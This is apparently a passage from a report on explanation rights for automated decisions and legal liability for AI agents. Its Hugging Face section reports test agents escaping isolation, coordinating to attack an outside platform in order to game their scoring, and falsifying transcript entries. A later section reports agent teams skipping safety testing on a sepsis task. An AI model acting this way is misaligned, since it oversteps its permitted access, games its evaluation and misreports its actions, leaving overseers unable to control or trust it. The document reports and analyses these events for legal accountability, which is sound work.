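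The Court also ruled on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that a country can't settle the question in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

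This EU procedure is fairer than letting the company decide, and it avoids a problem that American defendants faced when they asked for the source code of DNA software. They usually had to prove they needed the code before anyone outside the company had looked at it. But CK may still have to trust a judge's opinion of a formula she never sees, and the judge may need an expert's help to form that opinion.

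### Two true explanations

A **counterfactual explanation** states what would have had to be different for the result to change, as the Court suggested. Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for every 10,000 of annual income, takes away three for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least five points:

score = 2 × (income ÷ 10,000) − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her. It could tell her that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment (8 − 3 = 5), or that she would have passed with an income of 55,000 (11 − 6 = 5). Both explanations are true, and the lender chooses which one to give.

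Suppose one of the missed payments on a loan applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. If the lender's explanation mentions missed payments, she will probably check her record and find the mistake. If it mentions income, she may conclude that she needs a better-paid job. Even an honest lender could get into the habit of giving the second explanation, which is less likely to start a dispute.

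Counterfactuals are useful because a lender can produce them without understanding the program, even if it is a learned model that nobody can interpret. The lender changes one piece of data, runs the program again and sees whether the answer changes. This is more reliable than asking a chatbot for its reasons, which may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The lender needs to have kept the version of the program that made the decision.

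But a true counterfactual can leave out something important. If the lender also deducted points for the applicant's postcode, it could still be true that she would have passed with a higher income. She would not learn that her postcode had counted against her, which might be the only part of the decision she could challenge as discriminatory.

One remedy would be to require companies to state, for each factor, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision on its own. In the simple example, that would take two sentences. A real program may use dozens of factors, so the list could be long, and it could be incomplete because some decisions change only if several factors change together. It would also reveal something about how the lender weighs income against missed payments, which the lender might call a trade secret. The Court of Justice did not require such a list, so a company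 that offers one convenient counterfactual can argue that it has done enough.

### The newer right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The right seems to cover decisions a person makes with an AI system's help, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only those based solely on automated processing.

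The duty to explain falls on the deployer, such as the bank or employer that used the system. The developer only has to give the deployer the information it needs to do so. This is convenient for the affected person, who knows which bank refused the loan but may never have heard of the company that built the software. But if the developer's instructions are vague, the bank may have little to pass on.

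It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, because it is not among the provisions postponed in the Act's timetable as amended in July 2026, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, these rules start to apply on December 2, 2027.

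A deployer can therefore argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then, so it has no duty to explain their decisions. An affected person could answer that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86 when they rewrote the timetable. The deployer's argument seems stronger, because a right that depends on a classification is hard to apply before the classification exists. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

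*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The delay may last longer for some older systems, because the regulation also clarifies a grace period for types of high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date. Companies can keep selling these without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly.

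### What American law offers

American law is most specific about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. The lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. If the refusal relied on a credit report, another federal law lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute any errors in it.

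The applicant in the example would probably learn that both her income and her missed payments had counted against her, but not how much either would have to change. This explanation is less precise than a counterfactual, but it makes it harder for the lender to mention only the factor that suits it. She could also use her right to dispute the report to correct the missed payment that wasn't hers.

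When a public body makes the decision, a person can rely on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes two cases in which this right led to very different results.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. A program called COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its reoffending scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with other factors, when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighed each factor and which population it had compared him with, but its maker, Northpointe, treated that information as a trade secret.

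The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis already had enough information to challenge his risk scores. He could see the scores and check the criminal history used to produce them, and Northpointe, the program's maker, had published a general guide. The court relied on a New York study to find the program reasonably accurate, but acknowledged that nobody had completed a similar study in Wisconsin. It required future presentence reports to warn judges about the lack of a Wisconsin study and the program's secrecy.

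By checking the inputs, Loomis could have found a conviction that wasn't his, but not a factor that the program weighed too heavily. The warning doesn't show which scores are wrong, just as a chatbot's disclaimer doesn't show which answers are wrong.

The Houston teachers' case of 2017 concerned EVAAS, a program that rated teachers by their students' progress on tests. The school district used the ratings to decide bonuses and dismissals. SAS, which made the program, would not show the source code even to the district, which had never independently checked the ratings. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got far more access than any teacher could but still couldn't reproduce the ratings.

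EVAAS calculated all the scores together and compared each teacher with a statewide average, so correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The judge observed that "the accuracy of one score hinges upon the accuracy of all". He refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim, because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, but he didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if a public agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district then settled, agreeing not to fire teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

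Both courts let the company keep its secret, but the secrecy disadvantaged the defendant in Wisconsin and the public body in Houston. The Houston approach is fairer because the district chose to buy a program it couldn't explain and could have asked for better terms. However, due process binds only public bodies, so a worker could challenge a private employer's use of the same program only under other laws, such as those on discrimination.

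A third case, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), concerned a statistical tool that Idaho used to set budgets for disabled people's care. The state had cut some budgets without explanation. In the lawsuit, it had to give full access to the tool by producing its data, the weight of each variable and each participant's figures. When the participants asked for records of accuracy tests, they learned that the state had never run any. The judge ordered the state to test the tool regularly and to let participants see the materials behind their budgets.

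### How companies and agencies refuse access

Cen and colleagues collected these cases for a wider study of disputes over evidence about AI and older automated systems. They started with cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations between cases and searched for more with AI-assisted legal research tools. Many of the relevant orders were hard to find because they never appeared in published opinions. The final table covers thirteen cases or groups of cases and records which of ten recurring issues came up in each. The collection is useful for finding the arguments that companies and agencies use, but it can't show how often those arguments succeed in general.

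A company may argue that the person doesn't need what they are asking for, because a general description of its method is enough or because its own tests have already shown the system to be accurate. It may also play down the system's role, as the health insurer UnitedHealth did when it argued that a program used in decisions about care after a hospital stay only guided its doctors. Patients who sued got documents about how the program worked and what it was for, but the court denied them its source code, data and rules.

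Other arguments against disclosure are that it would reveal trade secrets, violate other people's privacy or take too much work. Michigan's unemployment agency made several of these arguments in litigation over MiDAS, a program that accused people of benefit fraud. It cited confidentiality to avoid producing a list of about 44,000 affected people, and estimated that having lawyers review one set of emails would cost $1.5 million. It also proposed to produce people's records by opening each screen in the program, printing it and scanning the printout. The other side's lawyers answered that one database query could export the same data. The court rejected the confidentiality and cost arguments, but by then some of the relevant mailboxes no longer existed.

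Companies can also resist disclosing information they hold. Job applicants are suing Workday, which makes software for screening applications, over alleged discrimination. Workday argued that data about who applied for which jobs belonged to the employers using its software, although Workday stored the data on its servers. It also withheld its internal audits, claiming legal privilege.

Together, these arguments can leave people unable to get evidence because they don't already have it, as happened to the sub-postmasters who needed Horizon's error log. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They found that many claims ended before trial, and that when courts did order disclosure, the flaws it revealed often led to settlements.

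### When several rules fit the same result

Very different rules can produce the same outputs, so a person who can see a system's outputs may still need to know the rule behind them, although companies sometimes argue that the outputs are enough. Suppose a lender refuses ten people who all live in one district and have all missed two payments. A rule that penalises missed payments would explain the refusals, and so would a rule that penalises the district. Only the second rule would suggest discrimination, and the ten refusals alone can't show which one the lender used.

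The court in *Pickett*, a New Jersey case about DNA software, recognised a version of this problem. A defendant can't tell from a single likelihood ratio which of the program's assumptions produced it.

The lender's case is easier to resolve, because someone could run the ten applications again with a different address and everything else unchanged. If the program now accepts some of them, the address mattered. This test requires the right to run the program but not to read its code. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a dispute about source code doesn't have to end in either full access or none.

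They propose that judges settle such disputes in three steps. A judge would first ask whether the person really needs more access, and whether access would help. The second step compares the request with the minimum that would let the person reproduce the basis of their claim. The request passes if

benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the minimum ÷ risk of the minimum

where the benefit is to the person asking and the risk is to the company. In the third step, the company can offer a safer alternative that is just as useful.

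Suppose the minimum is running test applications, which has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000, a ratio of 10. If reading the source code has a benefit of $1 million but a risk of $500,000, its ratio is 2, so the judge would refuse that request. A request for the minimum always passes the second step, because it is compared with itself. This is the proposal's best feature, since a company could no longer use a claim of secrecy to refuse everything.

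The numbers would be hard to estimate, and the company would usually know more about the risks than the judge. The study also measures benefit by what it would cost the person to get equivalent access without the company's help. Access to a huge collection of training data would therefore count as very valuable even if the data added little to the case. A judge could probably use the idea of a guaranteed minimum without doing the arithmetic.

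### Reasons, records or a human review

People who ask for an explanation may want the reasons for the decision, the records behind it, or a person to look at it again. The records are usually the most useful for contesting a decision.

The applicant whose payment record wrongly includes someone else's missed payment needs to see that record. The lender's reasons might direct her to it, but if they mention only her income, she will look in the wrong place. A human reviewer using the same wrong record will calculate the same score of 2 and confirm the refusal. Once she can prove the mistake, her score rises to 5 and she passes, even if no one explains the formula.

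In a Connecticut tenant-screening case, CoreLogic's program flagged Mikhail Arroyo's rental application because of a 2014 shoplifting charge. The landlord received only a computer-generated note that the application did not meet its criteria. When Arroyo's mother, who was his legal conservator, asked for his file, the company demanded a power of attorney that he lacked the legal capacity to sign. The charge had already been dropped, and anyone who saw the record could have pointed that out.

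Human review is better when the record is correct but the rule fits the case badly, for example if the applicant missed both payments while she was in hospital. The reviewer then needs the power to overrule the program and no strong reason to avoid using it. Houston's school district argued that its principals made the final decision about teachers, but its board wanted 85 percent of teachers with ineffective ratings to leave and judged principals by whether they met their targets.

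A person's own records are much less useful for showing that the whole system is faulty. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS decided fraud cases in Michigan without human involvement. It sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, and if they didn't reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud and impose penalties of up to four times the benefits they had received. Someone with a copy of their own file might have proved their innocence, but it took the state auditor's review of more than 22,000 of these findings to discover that 93 percent involved no fraud.

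## Who answers when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. It can cause harm directly, whereas a false credit score does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent may take hundreds of steps between the instruction and the result, choosing each one based on the last, with no person present at any of them.

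Small error rates add up over a long chain. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better. But a mistake it misses can be hard to find afterwards, because every later step may look reasonable given the one before. If several agents share the job, there may be no single step that looks wrong.

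### A forged invoice

Suppose a bakery uses an online bookkeeping service whose AI agent pays its bills. A fraudster emails an invoice for $18,000 that seems to come from the bakery's flour mill but gives a new bank account. The agent finds that the amount matches a real order. It asks a second agent to check the supplier, which reports that the mill is a genuine company with good credit. The first agent changes the account number and pays. Three weeks later, the real mill asks for its money.

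The second agent answered its question correctly, but the question didn't cover the account number. A lawyer who wants to know what went wrong could question people at four organisations.

| Who | What they could vouch for | From which records |
|---|---|---|
| User (the bakery) | What it asked the agent to do, what limits it set, what it had really ordered | Settings, orders, emails with the mill |
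| Deployer (the bookkeeping company) | The agents' instructions and permissions, the checks it required, the steps each agent took | Prompts, agent transcripts, approval rules |
| Developer (the company that built the model) | How it trained the model, and how often forged documents fooled the model in tests | Test results, incident reports, version history |
| Tool provider (the bank) | That a payment order arrived with valid credentials, and where the money went | Payment log, login records, fraud alerts |

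The bank's log is probably the most reliable of these records because neither agent could write to it, but it can't show why the agent paid. The transcripts might, although a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision. None of the four records can show for certain why the agent trusted the new account number.

A more useful question is whether the bookkeeping company required a phone call to the mill, on a number already on file, before the agent accepted new bank details. Calling to confirm is standard advice against invoice fraud. The company's staff can say whether it had this rule, and why or why not.

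### Contracts that nobody read

If the agent had ordered too much flour from the real mill, the law would be fairly clear that the bakery had to pay for it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did.

Cases are harder to resolve when a program agrees to something no person would have accepted. In 2017 a program belonging to the cryptocurrency trader B2C2 sold ether on Quoine's exchange at about 250 times the market price. A fault on the exchange had left the program without normal market data, so it used a fallback price its programmer had set. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

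Someone who knows that the other side is making a serious mistake generally can't hold them to the deal. In the B2C2 case, programs had made the trades on both sides, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. It found in 2020 that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won. The judges stressed that the program always gave the same output for the same input. A court would learn much less from the programmer of an agent built on a learned model, because no programmer would have chosen the agent's price in advance.

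The forged invoice created no valid contract with the fraudster, and paying a stranger doesn't usually settle a debt to someone else. The bakery still owes the mill, so the dispute is about who bears the $18,000 loss. The service's terms probably determine that. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear an AI agent's losses.

### Is an agent like an employee?

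An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a human bookkeeper at the service had carelessly paid the forged invoice, the bakery would not have to show that the service had hired or trained that person badly.

This rule would suit AI agents well, but it applies only when the wrong was committed by someone the victim could also sue. Software can't commit a legal wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The bakery therefore has to show that a person or company was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. It isn't enough to show that a careful bookkeeper would have phoned the mill and the agent didn't. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to hold companies to objective standards for their AI programs would bring the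 treatment of AI agents closer to that of human ones.

Employers' liability can also help us think about AI agents that exceed their instructions. In a 1968 case, a drunken sailor returning to a US Coast Guard ship turned wheels on the wall of a dry dock, flooding and damaging the dock. He was not trying to do anything for his employer, but a federal appeals court still held the government liable because damage by sailors returning from shore leave is a foreseeable risk of running a ship. On that reasoning, a company could not escape liability just because it had told its agent not to do something. The court would ask whether agents are known to do such things despite instructions.

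### The defence that the AI acted alone

The bakery could sue for negligence, arguing that a careful company would not let an agent change bank details and send money to the new account without verification. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially if the parties could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The company might also argue that the agent's own choice, not the company's conduct, caused the loss.

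A California law, AB 316, has ruled out that last argument since January 1, 2026. Under the text in Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a civil claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts considers the ban narrow but targeted.

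The rule that stops developers from telling a jury that an AI agent acted alone is narrow. It doesn't make anyone liable, and defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer may therefore be able to make a very similar argument, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

Foreseeability is different because it concerns people, so a lawyer can ask the engineers what their tests had shown and which incident reports they had read. The defence that an incident was unforeseeable also gets weaker over time, since each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

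### What the EU directive adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products, however careful they were. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Austria looks likely to be late, because its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after December 8.

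Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes her family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes, as well as injuries and most damage to private property. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.

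She would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If the case is still too technical for the claimant to prove after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In English criminal cases, by contrast, courts presume that the computer worked.

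Several other provisions suit agents well. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. It can't avoid liability through its terms of service, or reduce what it owes the victim because an outsider's act, such as sending the agent a malicious message, also contributed to the damage. But it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of learned models may rely on this defence often, because they can't fully predict what their models will do.

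The disclosure duty is also limited to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A manufacturer that never recorded the agent's steps has no record of them to disclose, so the presumption for failing to disclose might not apply. The missing records would make it harder for the manufacturer to rebut the other presumptions, but also harder for the woman to show that a defect was likely.

The directive doesn't help the bakery, because only natural persons can claim under it. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a private person whose agent paid a forged invoice would have to rely on other law too.

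A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covered testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before the system involved was on the market.

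### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known of these incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

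About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate found a way to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work. One agent acted as a coordinator, and nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

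The investigators established this from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, so they didn't have to rely on an agent's own account. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

Other findings were less certain. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, but the evidence for this motive came largely from what the agents wrote. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the transcripts afterwards, but they could not rule out that one had.

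There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could, but parts of the best outside account of the incident still depend on AI outputs that nobody can fully vouch for.

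*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers only July 7 to 13. It leaves out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. A court would probably care most about the safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated where they thought something important was missing.

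A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. METR has itself called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

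### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

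The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state accuses the company of refusing to hand over detailed information about the rest. It says investigators got "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

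No court has ruled on these allegations, but the state has chosen claims that it can prove with human witnesses. It is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it doesn't need to establish what any of the 700 agents was trying to do. It can question OpenAI's staff about how they designed the test environment, which safeguards they switched off and who was monitoring the agents. A criminal case would be much harder, because the main federal computer-crime law requires someone to have gained access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

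OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI allegedly misled. The state is also seeking orders that would force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and these probably matter more than the penalties.

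### Identifiers and logs

Some proposals would make it easier to find out who ran an agent and what it did. An **agent identifier** works like a car's number plate. If every agent had to carry one, Hugging Face could have seen at once whose agents were attacking it and called the company. An identifier doesn't show who was at fault, and it fails if an agent uses someone else's credentials. It would still help with the many agents that misbehave without trying to hide where they came from.

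Logs need protection because an agent may be able to change them. A common method is to add a fingerprint to each entry, which a program calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fᵢ = H(entryᵢ, fᵢ₋₁)

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, called a fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. If someone alters entry 5, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. They could recalculate all of these, but an outsider who already holds a copy of the latest fingerprint could still detect the change. This makes the log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, since people can detect a change but can't prevent it.

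Fingerprints don't help if an entry was false from the start, like the ones OpenAI's agents falsified. The best protection against that is a second record made by a system the agent doesn't control. In the bakery's case, an investigator could compare the agent's transcript with the bank's log. A law that required deployers to keep such records, and treated missing records as evidence against the deployers, would also fill the gap in the EU directive's disclosure duty.

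### When every agent leaves safety to another

Dividing a job among agents can make them less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so they had to choose.

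Teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The test included 28 sepsis patients, so the teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing an agent alone, or on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave.

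The researchers found what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and another AI model classified the agents' behaviour.

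On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In the bakery's case, this would mean making one agent responsible for whether the payment was genuine, not just for whether the mill existed.

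This is a good way to do the checking, but it doesn't make the lead agent accountable. The agent can't pay the bakery back or lose its job, and a judge would learn little by questioning it.

### A named person with real control

Many proposals would therefore name a responsible human. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does something similar inside the companies that build the most powerful models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

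The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers instead.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was clearly at fault,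 but so were the people who made her the only safeguard in a job that was mostly uneventful monitoring.

The bookkeeping company could easily create a similar job. An employee who has to approve 400 of the agents' payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Almost all of them will be genuine, so the employee will learn to click "approve". When a forged invoice gets through, the company can point to the employee's name in the log.

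It would be fairer to name the manager who decided how many payments one person should approve and which ones the agent could make alone. This manager could have required a phone call for new bank details, and can explain in court why there wasn't one. Coleman's "proximate witness" is meant to be this kind of person. Whoever oversees the agent must also be able to stop it without being punished for the delay.

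### Who pays?

A named manager usually can't afford to compensate the victims, so some proposals would require companies to insure their agents. Insurance pays the victim even if the deployer goes bankrupt. Insurers also have a reason to ask for logs and payment checks before selling a policy.

Compulsory insurance is difficult because many deployers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $50,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, and rarely more than 120, for a total of about $5 million. But if all the businesses use a model with the same hidden flaw, there could be a 1 percent chance that they all make a claim in the same year, at a cost of $500 million. The average loss is still $5 million a year, but many insurers could not survive the bad year. Compulsory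 insurance would probably need a cap on claims or a public fund to cover the largest losses.

A more radical idea is to make the agent itself a legal person, like a company, so that victims could sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. With this status, nobody would need to trace a decision back to a human. But an agent has only the money it is given, so a deployer could assign its riskiest work to an agent with an empty account, and the bakery would win its case but collect nothing. Lawmakers could require every agent to hold a minimum fund, but then the fund, rather than the agent's legal status, would protect victims. Compulsory insurance would provide the same protection without letting the deployer shift blame to the agent.
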